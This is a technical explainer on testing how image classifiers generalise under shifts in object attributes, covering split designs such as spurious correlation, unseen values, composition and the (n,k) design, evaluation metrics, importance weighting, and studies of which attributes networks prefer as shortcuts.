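# How image classifiers generalise when the distribution of object attributes shifts

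## What an attribute shift test is

An image classifier is a program that takes an image, as a grid of pixel values, and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "dog" or the name of a disease. Its designers assemble a training set of correctly labelled images instead of writing rules for telling a cat from a dog. A learning algorithm then adjusts the numbers inside the program until its labels mostly match the correct ones. Next, the designers try the program on a test set of labelled images that the algorithm never used. The classifier's accuracy is the share of test images it labels correctly.

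Researchers usually split one pool of images at random into training and test sets, so the two sets resemble each other. Accuracy on such a test set is called in-distribution accuracy. High in-distribution accuracy means that the classifier has done more than memorise its training images, but it doesn't show how the classifier will perform when the mix of images changes, as it does outside the laboratory. *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift* (Wiles, Gowal and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of medical classifiers that learn from one group of hospitals and may then fail on images from another. The cause of such a failure is hard to identify because the patients, the equipment and the staining of the tissue may all differ at once. An attribute shift test isolates one possible cause. Researchers build scenes whose main properties they control, change how often those properties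 appear between training and test, and keep everything else the same.

### Attributes, and how an image comes about

In a simple example, each image shows one object, which is a heart, a square or an ellipse and is coloured red, green or blue. The classifier must name the shape. Wiles and colleagues use these nine combinations of shape and colour as the running example for their framework, which later studies have adopted.

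Shape and colour are attributes here, red is an attribute value, and "red heart" is a combination. Shape is the label attribute, which the classifier has to predict. Colour is a nuisance attribute, which varies from image to image and which the classifier should ignore. The task determines these roles, so somebody who wanted a colour classifier could keep the same images and swap them.

The framework treats each image as the outcome of two steps. First comes a draw of attribute values, written y, from a distribution p(y). In the toy world p(y) is just a table of nine probabilities, one per combination. Then the renderer produces an image x from p(x | y), the distribution of images that a given combination can yield. Red hearts do not all look alike, since they differ in position, size and rotation, and this second step covers that variety. Multiplying the two gives the distribution of labelled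 images:

p(x, y) = p(y) · p(x | y)

Wiles and colleagues assume that hidden factors z underlie both the attribute values y and the image x. Averaging over z gives p(x | y) = ∫ p(x | z) p(z | y) dz. The integral accounts for everything about the scene that is not listed as an attribute.

In an attribute shift, the training distribution p_train(y) differs from the test distribution p_test(y), while p(x | y) is the same for both. For example, red hearts look the same in the test set as in training, but they are more or less common.

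Training lowers a classifier's average loss, which grows as its answers depart from the correct labels. This average is the expected value of L(y_label, f(x)) over the training distribution, where f is the classifier. The expression has no term for colour, so a rule based on colour counts as good if it produces the right shape names on the training images.

Suppose the training set has 900 images, in which hearts are mostly red, squares mostly green and ellipses mostly blue:

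| | Red | Green | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart | 270 | 15 | 15 |
| Square | 15 | 270 | 15 |
| Ellipse | 15 | 15 | 270 |

Wiles and colleagues give every combination the same probability in the test set. Here that probability is one ninth, so a test set of 900 images has 100 of each combination. Every attribute value then gets equal weight, and no attribute carries information about another. *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (2025) keeps this uniform test.

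Two hypothetical classifiers illustrate the extremes. The first uses only the object's outline and is always right on both distributions. The second uses only colour, and labels anything red a heart, anything green a square and anything blue an ellipse. On 900 fresh images in the training proportions, the colour rule gets 810 right, so its in-distribution accuracy is 90%. On the uniform test it gets 300 right, so its shifted accuracy is 33%, no better than guessing. The generalisation gap is in-distribution accuracy minus shifted accuracy, which is about 57 percentage points for the colour rule and zero for the outline rule. A trained network's gap can fall anywhere between these two values.

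### When combinations are missing altogether

The support of a distribution is the set of combinations that have a probability above zero. In the table above, all nine cells contain images, so training and test have the same support and only the proportions differ. This affects what a classifier could in principle learn, because 90 of the 900 training images contradict the colour rule and each adds to the loss of a classifier that follows it.

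If every 15 becomes 0 and every 270 becomes 300, the support shrinks to three combinations. The colour rule and the outline rule are then both right on every training image. In-distribution accuracy can't distinguish them either, because it is measured on the same three combinations. The design of the network and the learning algorithm, rather than the labels, determine which rule the classifier learns.

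Some researchers go further and make the two supports disjoint, so that no combination of attributes occurs in both training and test. *Visual Representation Learning Does Not Generalize Strongly Within the Same Domain* (Schott, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2021) uses such splits for its whole benchmark. *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2025) uses them on a square grid. Two attributes with n values each give n² cells, and the classifier trains on some cells and is tested only on the others.

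The size of the gap depends heavily on the test distribution, even for the same classifier. After training on the three cells above, the colour rule scores 33% on a uniform test, because a third of the test images come from cells where the rule works. On a test made only of the six unseen cells, it scores zero. The gap is 67 points on the first test and 100 on the second. Gaps from two studies are comparable only if the studies used the same kind of test distribution.

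The tests may also differ in what the models have to predict. Schott and colleagues have their models estimate all the attributes of a scene at once, so no attribute is a nuisance, and they score the estimates with R², a measure of how closely predicted numbers track true ones. Uselis and colleagues have theirs predict two attributes and report the average accuracy over the pair, while Wiles and colleagues have theirs predict one.

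### How this differs from blur and noise

Much earlier work on robustness instead degraded ordinary test images, for instance by blurring them or adding random noise to the pixels. The share of red hearts can stay the same, but a red heart now looks unlike any red heart in the training set. In the framework's terms, p(x | y) changes and p(y) does not, which is the reverse of an attribute shift. Schott and colleagues draw this contrast too. Their tests use different values and combinations of the attributes that already varied in training, without introducing any new kind of variation.

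They also define the second step more strictly than Wiles and colleagues do. In their version, y includes every attribute of the scene and determines the image exactly through x = g(y), where g is the same function in training and test. They assume that g never maps two different values of y to the same image. If this holds, the correct answer can always be recovered from the pixels, so ambiguous images cannot explain a classifier's errors.

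Whether blur counts as an attribute shift depends partly on how attributes are defined. One could add "amount of blur" to the list of attributes and describe a blurred test set as a shift to a value absent from training. Wiles and colleagues rule this out by requiring training to include at least two values of the attribute, so that a classifier has some chance to learn that the attribute is irrelevant. A training set of sharp images contains only one value of blur, so it doesn't meet this condition.

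A failure therefore means something different in each kind of test. A classifier that gets a blurred heart wrong has failed on an unfamiliar pattern of pixels, whereas one trained on red hearts and blue squares that gets a blue heart wrong has failed on a new combination of a familiar colour and a familiar shape.

### Why researchers render their scenes

Web photographs are hard to use for an attribute shift test, even though large vision models learn from them, because nobody can set the attributes of a found photograph. Snow comes with winter light and cows come with grass, so a collector who wants cows on snow, in the same light as cows on grass, has to hope that somebody took the picture. *CLEVR* (Johnson, Fei-Fei and colleagues, 2016) gives an example from question answering, where a model gets an image and a question in English. A model may answer "What covers the ground?" correctly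 without understanding the scene, because people tend to ask that question about pictures with snow in them.

Even very large datasets lack many combinations of objects and attributes. LAION-400M contains 400 million images with accompanying text. Uselis and colleagues made a large matrix of nouns and adjectives, marked each pair that occurs together in the dataset, and found that most cells were empty. They give "tiny seat" and "melted apple" as examples of plausible combinations that are rare or absent.

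The matrix is a rough guide to what the images contain, because it records the words in captions, and the caption of a photograph of a tiny seat may well not mention its size. Some of the empty cells also stand for things that hardly exist. The small excerpt that Uselis and colleagues print crosses seat, apple, bed and cheese with tiny, liquid, melted and electric, and collecting more images would turn up few examples of electric cheese. But combinations would be missing even if the captions were complete, because, as Schott and colleagues note, the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of attributes. Ten attributes with ten values each give ten billion combinations, 25 for every image in LAION-400M.

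With a renderer the experimenter picks the cell and gets the image. The price is that the scenes are simple.

### The main scene sets

Four image datasets recur in this literature. *dSprites* (Matthey, Higgins and colleagues, 2017) is the plainest, with flat white shapes in images of 64 by 64 pixels. Shapes3D, from *3D Shapes Dataset* (Burgess and Kim, 2018), shows a solid object in a room with a coloured floor and wall. MPI3D, from *On the Transfer of Inductive Bias from Simulation to the Real World* (Gondal, Wüthrich and colleagues, 2019), shows an object on the tip of a robot arm. CLEVR, by Johnson and colleagues, is the only one of the four with several objects in a scene.

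| Scene set | Attributes (number of values) | Images |
|---|---|---|
| dSprites | shape (3), scale (6), orientation (40), horizontal position (32), vertical position (32) | 737,280 |
| Shapes3D | floor hue (10), wall hue (10), object hue (10), scale (8), shape (4), orientation (15) | 480,000 |
| MPI3D | object colour (6), object shape (6), object size (2), camera height (3), background colour (3), two arm joints (40 each) | 1,036,800 in each of three versions |
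| CLEVR | for each of three to ten objects: shape (3), size (2), material (2), colour (8), position | 100,000 |

The first three datasets are complete grids. Each combination of attribute values occurs exactly once, so the number of images is the product of the numbers of values in the row. A researcher can therefore create an attribute shift without rendering new images, by choosing which of the stored images go into training. For example, Shapes3D has 4 shapes and 10 object hues, which make a grid of 40 cells like the one above. Each cell contains 12,000 images that differ in floor, wall, scale and orientation.

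All the shapes in the original dSprites are white, so studies that need colour to vary use a coloured variant. When orientation is the label, Uselis and colleagues keep only the hearts, because squares and ellipses have rotational symmetries that make their orientation hard to determine.

Gondal and colleagues created MPI3D because cameras and real surfaces add imperfections that renderers leave out, such as colour fringes from the lens and uneven reflections. They built a closed rig with three cameras at different heights, 3D-printed the objects, and photographed every combination while the arm stepped through its positions. They then rendered the same combinations twice, once as realistically as they could and once in a deliberately simplified style. A researcher can therefore run the same attribute shift on photographs and on renderings. Training on the renderings and testing on the photographs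 would be a different experiment, because it changes p(x | y).

The assumption that the pixels determine every attribute is less secure for the photographs. *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style* (2021) tested the photographed version of MPI3D at 64 by 64 pixels and found that a network trained directly on the correct values could consistently recover only five of the seven attributes. Object shape and size were somewhat ambiguous even in the original images. A low score for shape on small MPI3D photographs may therefore be partly due to the images themselves, so in-distribution accuracy is the figure to check first.

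CLEVR is a random sample of scenes, because there are too many possible combinations of objects for a complete grid. Its objects come in 96 kinds, which gives about 152,000 ways to choose just three, even ignoring their positions. Johnson and colleagues rendered the scenes with slightly varying lights and camera, and used 70,000 for training and 15,000 each for validation and test. They made the dataset for question answering, with about a million questions, but they also recorded the position and attributes of every object, so other researchers can use the images for plain classification.

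## How the training and test scenes are split

With a complete grid of stored scenes, building a split means choosing how many training images each combination gets and which combinations go into the test set. The table shows seven ways to do this for the grid of three shapes and three colours, using illustrative counts. Every training set has 900 images, and each group of three numbers gives the counts for red, green and blue.

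| Split | Hearts | Squares | Ellipses | Combinations in the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious correlation | 270, 15, 15 | 15, 270, 15 | 15, 15, 270 | all nine |
| Low-data drift | 10, 145, 145 | 10, 145, 145 | 10, 145, 145 | all nine |
| Unseen value | 0, 150, 150 | 0, 150, 150 | 0, 150, 150 | all nine |
| Composition | 180, 180, 180 | 180, 0, 0 | 180, 0, 0 | the four zeros |
| Interpolation | 150, 0, 150 | 150, 0, 150 | 150, 0, 150 | the three zeros |
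| Extrapolation | 150, 150, 0 | 150, 150, 0 | 150, 150, 0 | the three zeros |
| (n,k) design, n = 3, k = 2 | 150, 150, 0 | 0, 150, 150 | 150, 0, 150 | the three zeros |

### Correlated, rare and missing values

Wiles and colleagues define spurious correlation, low-data drift and the unseen value (which they call "unseen data shift") by placing a condition on the training distribution. The test distribution is uniform in all three cases.

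Two attributes a and b are spuriously correlated if they are independent in the test but, in training,

p_train(yᵃ | all other attributes, including yᵇ) > p_train(yᵃ | all other attributes except yᵇ)

The inequality means that knowing b makes some value of a more likely. For example, a training image in the first row of the table shows a heart with probability 1/3, which rises to 0.9 if the object is red. The inequality can't hold for every value of a, because the probabilities of the three shapes add up to one. In this example, knowing that the object is red makes hearts more likely and the other two shapes less likely.

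Wiles and colleagues set the strength of the correlation by adding N images from the uncorrelated distribution to all the images that follow the correlation. The first row of the table corresponds to 765 images that follow the correlation plus N = 135 uncorrelated images spread evenly over the nine cells.

Low-data drift requires that some value v of an attribute is much rarer in training than in the test:

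p_train(yᵃ = v) ≪ p_test(yᵃ = v)

In the second row, red objects make up 3% of the training images and 33% of the test images. They divide evenly into hearts, squares and ellipses, so a classifier can't use colour to predict shape. However, the training set may contain too few red objects for it to learn to recognise their shapes. The definition sets no threshold for rarity. Wiles and colleagues again vary a number N, this time the number of images from the rare region. They draw a different set of rare images for each of five random seeds, since the result from only ten red hearts could depend on which ten were drawn.

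For an unseen value the training probability is exactly zero:

p_train(yᵃ = v) = 0 and p_test(yᵃ = v) > 0

Training must still include at least two other values. In the third row, only a third of the test images are red because the test is uniform. A classifier that is perfect on green and blue and guesses at random on red would still score 78%.

With one label attribute and one nuisance attribute, every other shift can be built from these. The probability of a cell, meaning one combination of label and nuisance values, is p(yˡ | yᵃ) · p(yᵃ), where yˡ is the label and yᵃ is the nuisance attribute. Spurious correlation changes p(yˡ | yᵃ), while low-data drift and unseen values change p(yᵃ). The table shows the same separation, with 300 images of every colour in the first row and each colour's images divided evenly among the shapes in the second and third.

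### Composition, interpolation and extrapolation

Schott and colleagues never test on a combination used in training. They build their composition split by removing a corner of the grid. In the table, the training set keeps all hearts and all red objects, and the test set consists of green and blue squares and ellipses. Every shape and every colour still appears in training.

Interpolation and extrapolation remove whole values, so on the grid they look like unseen-value splits. They are defined by where the missing value falls in the attribute's order, so the attribute must have one. If the colours run from red through green to blue, leaving out green tests interpolation and leaving out blue tests extrapolation. Schott and colleagues don't split along shape, which has no natural order, or along attributes with only two values. The composition row therefore departs from their practice, and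 would be closer to it with three sizes in place of the three shapes.

Their actual splits use several attributes at once. For extrapolation, they set a threshold on each ordered attribute, and an image goes into the test set if any of its values is above the threshold. In dSprites, for example, every image with a horizontal position above 24, on a scale from 0 to 31, is a test image whatever its other values are. For interpolation, they hold out values at regular intervals within the range, and an image with at least one held-out value goes into the test set. They build the composition split like the extrapolation split but swap training and test, so every training image has at least one value above its threshold and no test image has any.

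Every split puts about 30% of the images in the training set, which determines how large the cuts are. If a dataset has four ordered attributes, all cut in the same proportion, the extrapolation split keeps about 74% of each attribute's values for training, since 0.74⁴ is roughly 0.30. In the composition split, the held-out corner has to span about 91.5% of each attribute's range, since 0.915⁴ is roughly 0.70. The baseline is a random split with the same train/test proportions, so a small training set can't explain a drop in performance relative to it.

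An extrapolation image may have several unseen values at once, which makes it hard to tell which of them caused an error. Schott and colleagues therefore also define a subset of test images with exactly one unseen value, so they can score the unfamiliar attribute separately from the familiar ones. The subset is empty for composition because every value occurs in training.

### The (n,k) design

In the composition row of the table, red appears with three shapes and green with only one. Uselis and colleagues remove this imbalance with their (n,k) design. On their n × n grid, every value appears in training with exactly k values of the other attribute. This gives n·k training combinations and leaves n(n − k) for the test.

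The selection follows a fixed rule. If the values are numbered from 0 to n − 1, value i of one attribute goes with values i, i + 1, and so on up to i + k − 1 of the other, starting again from 0 after the last. With n = 4 and k = 2:

| | Colour 0 | Colour 1 | Colour 2 | Colour 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape 0 | train | train | test | test |
| Shape 1 | test | train | train | test |
| Shape 2 | test | test | train | train |
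| Shape 3 | train | test | test | train |

Uselis and colleagues use these numbers in their example, which gives 4 × 2 = 8 training combinations and 4 × (4 − 2) = 8 test combinations. If each object can also take 8 positions and 12 rotations, each combination has 8 × 12 = 96 distinct images, so the training set can hold at most 8 × 96 = 768 images.

The main use of the design is to vary training set size and coverage (k/n) separately. With n = 4, for example, a training set of 768 images can contain 8 combinations with 96 images each (k = 2) or 12 combinations with 64 images each (k = 3), which raises coverage from 50% to 75%. One can also add images while keeping n and k fixed.

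Changing n is a less controlled comparison because other things change with it. With k fixed at 2, increasing n from 4 to 10 lowers coverage from 50% to 20% and the accuracy of random guessing from 25% to 10%. The values can also become harder to tell apart. When an attribute has more than n values, Uselis and colleagues pick n of them spread evenly over the list, so the chosen values are closer together when n is larger. For example, picking four of eight hues takes every second one, while picking all eight includes hues that are next to each other.

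### How much a test image shares with training

With three or more attributes, "unseen combination" is ambiguous. A large blue ellipse may be missing from training even though large ellipses, blue ellipses and large blue objects all occur there, or large ellipses of any colour may be missing. *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* (Camposampiero, Barbiero and colleagues, 2025) introduced a number that distinguishes these cases.

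Let I be the number of attributes that the model must predict. For a test image, find the training image that agrees with it on the most attributes, and call the number of agreements κ. In a test of unseen combinations κ can be at most I − 1, because full agreement would mean that the combination occurs in training. The compositional similarity index c is the lower limit:

c ≤ κ ≤ I − 1

When c is small, test images can have little in common with any training image. At c = 0, some test images share no attribute value with the training images. When c is between 1 and I − 1, the test images show new combinations of attribute values seen in training. When c = I, the test is an ordinary in-distribution test.

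Adding three sizes to the grid makes 27 combinations, which can illustrate how c changes the split. The marked values are ellipse, blue and large, one for each attribute. A combination may stay in training if it has at most c marked values.

| c | Marked values allowed in training | Training combinations | Held-out combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 8 | 19 |
| 1 | at most one | 20 | 7 |
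| 2 | at most two | 26 | 1 |
| 3 | any number | 27 | 0 |

At c = 2, the training set lacks only the large blue ellipse, which shares two values with its closest training images, such as the large red ellipse. At c = 1, the split also removes all other large ellipses, blue ellipses and large blue objects, so seven combinations are held out in total. Six of these have two marked values and still share two values with some training image. For example, the small blue ellipse shares "small" and "ellipse" with the small red ellipse. The large blue ellipse now shares only one value with its closest training images. In general, a held-out image with m marked values shares I − m + c values with its closest training image. This number is c when all the image's values are marked and I − 1 when m = c + 1, which are the two limits in the definition.

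Overlap alone doesn't distinguish unseen values from unseen combinations. If red is missing from training, as in the third row of the first table, a red heart still shares its shape with the green hearts. The overlap reaches zero at c = 0 because every attribute then has a value missing from training, so the size, colour and shape of a large blue ellipse are all new.

Camposampiero and colleagues call the case c = 1 "disentangled" compositional generalisation and the cases from c = 2 to I − 1 "entangled", because only c = 1 requires a model to keep every pair of attributes separate. For example, a model might merge size and shape into a single feature, with one setting for "large ellipse", another for "small heart" and so on. At c = 2 it can still get the large blue ellipse right, because it was trained on large red and green ellipses and only has to add the colour. At c = 1 it has no setting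 for a large ellipse, because it was never trained on one. It could still get four of the seven held-out combinations right, since only the other three contain a large ellipse.

The index also lets us compare other designs on one scale. Camposampiero and colleagues put the composition split of Schott and colleagues at c = I − 1, the easiest level with unseen combinations. The (n,k) design has I = 2, so c = 1 and c = I − 1 are the same level.

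### Removing regions in one pass

A simple way to test unseen combinations of many attributes is to take them two at a time: hold out some combinations of shape and colour, train a model, then start again with shape and size. Five attributes make ten pairs, so this takes ten training runs for every architecture and random seed. Camposampiero and colleagues replace these runs with one. They call their procedure orthotopic evaluation, after the orthotope, a rectangular box in any number of dimensions. It works as follows:

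1. Set a threshold for each attribute. The values at or above it are the marked ones.
2. List every subset of c + 1 attributes. (The formula in the published pseudo-code uses c + 1, although the comment beside it says c.)
3. Take one subset and ignore all other attributes. Remove from the training set every image whose values are marked for each attribute in the subset.
4. Repeat this for the remaining subsets. The images that survive are the training set, and the removed images are the test set.

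Camposampiero and colleagues illustrate step 3 with five images, each described by three attribute values: (0,3,2), (2,4,0), (3,4,2), (1,1,1) and (1,3,2). The subset consists of the first two attributes, with thresholds of 2 and 1. Only (2,4,0) and (3,4,2) reach both thresholds, so they move to the test set.

The drawback of the single run is that it leaves more out of the training data. It holds out about 40% of the images, and the model predicts three to six attributes. Camposampiero and colleagues trained a separate model for each pair of attributes, held out 10% of the combinations, and had each model predict only its two attributes.

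If the marked values stayed the same, lowering c would also reduce the amount of training data, as the drop from 26 combinations to 8 in the last table shows. To separate the effect of c from that of data size, Camposampiero and colleagues change the thresholds with c so that roughly 60% of the images remain for training at every c except 0. In Shapes3D, they mark the top three of the ten floor hues at c = 1 and the top eight at c = 4. They can't keep 60% at c = 0, because dropping just one value from each of the five attributes leaves only 0.9³ × 7/8 × 3/4, or 48%, of Shapes3D.

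### Further choices

The choice of which attributes the model predicts can change how hard a split is. On dSprites, Wiles and colleagues found that a split that is difficult with shape as the label can be trivial with colour as the label. The choice also matters when a value is missing from training. A classifier can name the shape of a red object without ever having seen red if colour is a nuisance attribute, but if colour is the label, no training image has "red" as its correct answer, so an ordinary classifier has no way to learn when to give it. This is the situation at c = 0 in the tests of Camposampiero and colleagues. The models of Schott and colleagues output numbers, so they could in principle continue a scale beyond its training range.

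Designers also leave out attributes that would distort the test, as Camposampiero and colleagues do with orientation in dSprites.

The excluded region can vary in size, number and place. Camposampiero and colleagues describe all three options, though they keep them fixed in their experiments apart from the adjustment for c:

- *Size.* The marked range can grow until only one value of each attribute remains unmarked. A larger region leaves fewer training images and fewer combinations, so the test becomes harder for both reasons.
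- *Number.* A designer can remove the boxes for some subsets of attributes and leave the others in training. This saves data when an attribute has few values, but the test then covers only the chosen subsets.
- *Place.* A box in a corner removes the extremes of ordered attributes such as size, while a box in the middle leaves familiar values on both sides. A model that can interpolate but not extrapolate may do better with the box in the middle. For unordered attributes the place makes no difference.

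The studies also use different metrics. Wiles and colleagues score one attribute, Uselis and colleagues average over two, and Camposampiero and colleagues use exact match, which counts an image as correct only if every predicted attribute is right.

Average accuracy and exact match can differ a lot for the same predictions. If a model names shape, colour and size and gets each right on 90% of the test images, its average accuracy is 90%. Its exact match is also 90% if all the errors fall on the same images, but 70% if no image has more than one error, and about 73% if the errors are independent. A model that always gets colour right and shape wrong has an average accuracy of 50% over the two attributes and an exact match of zero.

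Schott and colleagues use R², which they compute for each attribute i as

R²ᵢ = 1 − MSEᵢ / σᵢ²

MSEᵢ is the mean squared difference between the predicted and true values on the test set, and σᵢ² is the variance of the attribute over the whole dataset. A perfect model has an R² of 1. A model that always predicts the average scores 0 on a test set with the same mix of values as the full dataset, but it can score below 0 on a shifted one. For example, if an attribute takes the values 0, 0.5 and 1 equally often, its variance is 1/6. If the test set contains only the value 1, always predicting 0.5 gives a squared error of 0.25 and an R² of −0.5. Schott and colleagues show negative scores as zero in their plots and give the unclipped values in an appendix.

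With R², predictions close to the true value get partial credit. In the same example, a prediction of 0.9 scores 0.94. Partial credit makes sense for size or position but less sense for shape, which Schott and colleagues also encode as a number, because confusing shape 0 with shape 2 then produces four times the squared error of confusing it with shape 1.

Finally, researchers must choose which version of a model to test, because accuracy on the shifted images can rise and fall during training and they usually try several settings of the learning algorithm. Wiles and colleagues select the version with the highest accuracy on held-out images from the training distribution, at least for the rendered datasets. Uselis and colleagues select the training epoch that does best on the test set itself, a method known as oracle selection. They do this to give the models the most favourable conditions,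 so their scores are best-case results.

In their pair-by-pair experiments, Camposampiero and colleagues compared the test accuracy obtained under several selection rules with the best that each model reached at any point in training. Selecting on held-out images with familiar combinations did best, but accuracy was still 9.26 percentage points below that peak on average. Selecting on one combination kept out of training for the purpose, which resembles the real test more closely, gave accuracy 9.97 points below the peak.

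## Training sets with correlated or rare attributes

A correlation misleads a classifier because a rule based on the wrong attribute can remove most of the training loss. The smallest example has two shapes and two colours, with shape as the label. The table gives the share of training images with each combination of shape and colour.

| | Red | Blue |
|---|---|---|
| Heart | 45% | 5% |
| Square | 5% | 45% |

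A rule that uses only colour labels every red object a heart and every blue object a square. It is right on 45 + 45 = 90% of the training images. On a uniform test set, where each combination of colour and shape makes up 25% of the images, it is right on 25 + 25 = 50%, the accuracy expected from random guessing.

Using colour alone can cut a classifier's training loss by more than half. For a classifier that outputs probabilities, the usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the correct label. A classifier that ignores the image and gives each shape a probability of one half has a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69 per image. A classifier that uses only colour does best by giving a probability of 0.9 to the shape that goes with that colour in 90% of the images. Its average loss is then −0.9 ln 0.9 − 0.1 ln 0.1, or about 0.33. Recognising shape would remove the remaining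 loss, but about 70% of it comes from the tenth of the images that have the less common pairing of colour and shape.

A large network can also eliminate the remaining training errors without learning shape, by memorising the particular red squares and blue hearts in its training set. Its training accuracy is then 100%, but it still depends on colour for new images, so its accuracy is 90% in distribution and 50% after the shift. Measuring accuracy on new images separately in each cell reveals this dependence, because accuracy is near 100% in the two common cells and near zero in the two rare ones.

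### Weighting the rare combinations

If the designers know the colour and shape of every training image, they can correct the proportions. They multiply the loss on each image by an importance weight:

W(y) = p_test(y) / p_train(y)

In the example, the common cells get a weight of 0.25/0.45, about 0.56, and the rare cells get 0.25/0.05 = 5. If ℓ(y) is the classifier's average loss on images of combination y, the weighted training loss is

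Σ p_train(y) · W(y) · ℓ(y) = Σ p_test(y) · ℓ(y)

The right-hand side is the average loss on the test distribution. The two sides are equal because p(x | y), and therefore ℓ(y), is the same in training and test. Under these weights, the colour rule's training accuracy drops from 90% to 0.9 × 0.56 = 50%, and the rule loses its advantage.

Wiles and colleagues apply the weights by resampling, drawing each training image with a probability proportional to its weight rather than with equal probability, as in ordinary training. In a training set of 100 rare images and 900 common ones, each rare image is drawn nine times as often as each common one.

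Weighting has two limits even when every cell contains some images. First, it counts the rare images more heavily but adds no new ones. A standard formula for the effective size of a weighted sample, (ΣW)² / ΣW², gives 360 for the 1,000 images here, so the weighted average is about as noisy as an average over 360 images from the uniform distribution. Second, once a network has memorised the training set and classifies every image in it correctly, its loss is close to zero whatever the image weights are, so changing them makes little difference.

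The weight is undefined for an empty cell. If the training set has no blue hearts, the formula gives 0.25/0. Substituting a very large number doesn't help, because there is no image to apply it to. The sum on the left has no term for blue hearts, and the training set contains no measurement of the classifier's loss on a quarter of the test data.

### When two attributes always coincide

Suppose both rare cells are empty, so the training set consists of red hearts labelled 1 and blue squares labelled 2. Someone who wants a shape classifier and someone who wants a colour classifier would supply the same images with the same labels. Wiles and colleagues always add at least one uncorrelated image to their correlated training sets because, they note, the correct label is ill defined without it.

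Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, put the point in terms of the network's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Let Θ_diag be all the parameter settings with zero loss on the coinciding images, and let Θ_colour and Θ_shape be the settings that classify every combination correctly by colour or by shape. Then

Θ_colour ⊂ Θ_diag, Θ_shape ⊂ Θ_diag, Θ_colour ∩ Θ_shape = ∅

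Both kinds of classifier solve the training task perfectly. No setting belongs to both kinds, because a colour classifier must label a blue heart 2 and a shape classifier must label it 1.

There are other solutions too. In the example, a consistent rule can give four different pairs of answers on the two missing cells:

| Rule for answering 1 | Red square | Blue heart | Accuracy if shape is the label | Accuracy if colour is the label |
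|---|---|---|---|---|
| The object is a heart | 2 | 1 | 100% | 50% |
| The object is red | 1 | 2 | 50% | 100% |
| It is both red and a heart | 2 | 2 | 75% | 75% |
| It is red or a heart | 1 | 1 | 75% | 75% |

All four have perfect training and in-distribution accuracy, so the outcome depends on the learner. Researchers describe this as a preference for one attribute, meaning only that this attribute determines the trained network's answers.

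### Which attributes networks prefer

To measure these preferences, Scimeca and colleagues used dSprites in four colours. In the training set, colour, scale, shape and orientation each had three values, which always matched the class, while the remaining attributes varied at random. They then tested the network on all combinations and scored the same answers four times, once with each attribute as the correct label. For example, a small blue triangle might belong to class 1 by scale, class 2 by shape and class 3 by colour, so the network's answer shows which attribute it followed. A network that follows one attribute perfectly scores 100% on that attribute and one third on each of the others, because any two attributes agree in a third of the combinations.

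Scimeca and colleagues ran the experiment in 2021 on a plain fully connected network, a small convolutional network (ResNet20) and a vision transformer, which cuts the image into patches and relates them to one another. They trained each from ten random starting points. All three scored close to 100% on colour. The fully connected network and the transformer scored 33.3% on every other attribute, the lowest score the design allows for a network that follows colour perfectly. ResNet20 remained somewhat sensitive to scale, shape and orientation, in that order. When colour was left out of the coinciding attributes, the networks relied on scale instead.

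Scimeca and colleagues also tried photographs of faces, with ethnicity, gender and age as the coinciding attributes. The networks relied most on ethnicity and least on age, but none of the three attributes could account for the networks' perfect accuracy on images where the attributes coincided. The researchers suspect that some unlabelled property of the photographs also coincided with the classes. A complete grid such as dSprites makes that much less likely, since all attributes outside the chosen set vary independently.

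They attribute the order to networks relying more on attributes that are simpler to compute. To estimate how simple each attribute is, they trained narrower and wider versions of ResNet20 on that attribute alone and looked for the smallest version with a training error below 1%.

| Attribute | Parameters needed |
|---|---|
| Colour | 1,200 |
| Scale | 4,600 |
| Shape | 17,600 |
| Orientation | more than 273,000 |

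None of the versions they tried was large enough for orientation. The ranking is the same as ResNet20's order of preference.

The theory behind this uses Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given output. Earlier work had argued that if one picks a network's parameters at random, the probability of getting a particular function f obeys

p(f) ≲ 2^(−a·K(f) + b)

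where K(f) is an approximate measure of the function's complexity and a and b are constants. The ceiling on the probability falls exponentially as complexity grows. If simple rules take up far more of the parameter space than complex ones, training is more likely to end at a simple rule.

Scimeca and colleagues looked for signs of this in ResNet20. They took a network that classified images by one attribute, shifted its parameters in a random direction and retrained it for 50 epochs (passes through the data). Networks that had used colour returned to it even after large shifts. Networks that had used shape, scale or orientation moved towards colour as the shifts grew. The researchers also connected a colour-based network to an orientation-based one by a curve of parameter settings that all had almost no training loss. Networks along the curve classified by colour until close to the orientation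 end.

The evidence is consistent with the theory but doesn't prove it. Two rankings of four attributes would agree by chance one time in 24. The experiment with shifted parameters also ranked shape ahead of scale, the reverse of their order in the other two rankings. The formula gives only an upper bound on the probability of a function under random parameters, whereas real training uses gradient descent from a starting point.

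Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, examined what happens inside a network to an attribute it does not rely on for its answers. They used images of a single object in one of ten shapes, ten textures and ten colours, and rendered 100 versions of every combination with random positions and rotations, 100,000 images in total. After training a network, they froze it and fitted a simple linear classifier, called a decoder, to the activations of one of its upper layers. If the decoder can recover an attribute from the activations, the network still represents that attribute, whether or not it uses it to classify images.

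Colour was already perfectly decodable from the last convolutional layer of two untrained networks, whose parameters were still random: AlexNet, an older convolutional network, and ResNet-50, a deeper one. Shape was the next easiest to decode and texture the hardest. Both networks were then trained on images in which two attributes coincided. When the attributes were colour and shape, colour was almost perfectly decodable after training and shape much less so. When they were shape and texture, shape was easier to decode. The less decodable attribute was sometimes harder to recover than before training, even though it predicted the label perfectly. In AlexNet, this happened to shape in two of the three layers examined. Training a decoder on an untrained network may therefore be a way to forecast, with little compute, which attribute will be easier to decode after training.

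Hermann and Lampinen also varied how strongly a second attribute correlated with the label, while the first always predicted the label perfectly. At a strength of 0.5, for example, half of all triangles are red and the other half have some other colour. For most of the range, the second attribute stayed about as decodable as in the untrained network or became less so, and the amount of suppression hardly changed with the correlation. Training made it slightly more decodable only at a correlation of 0.9.

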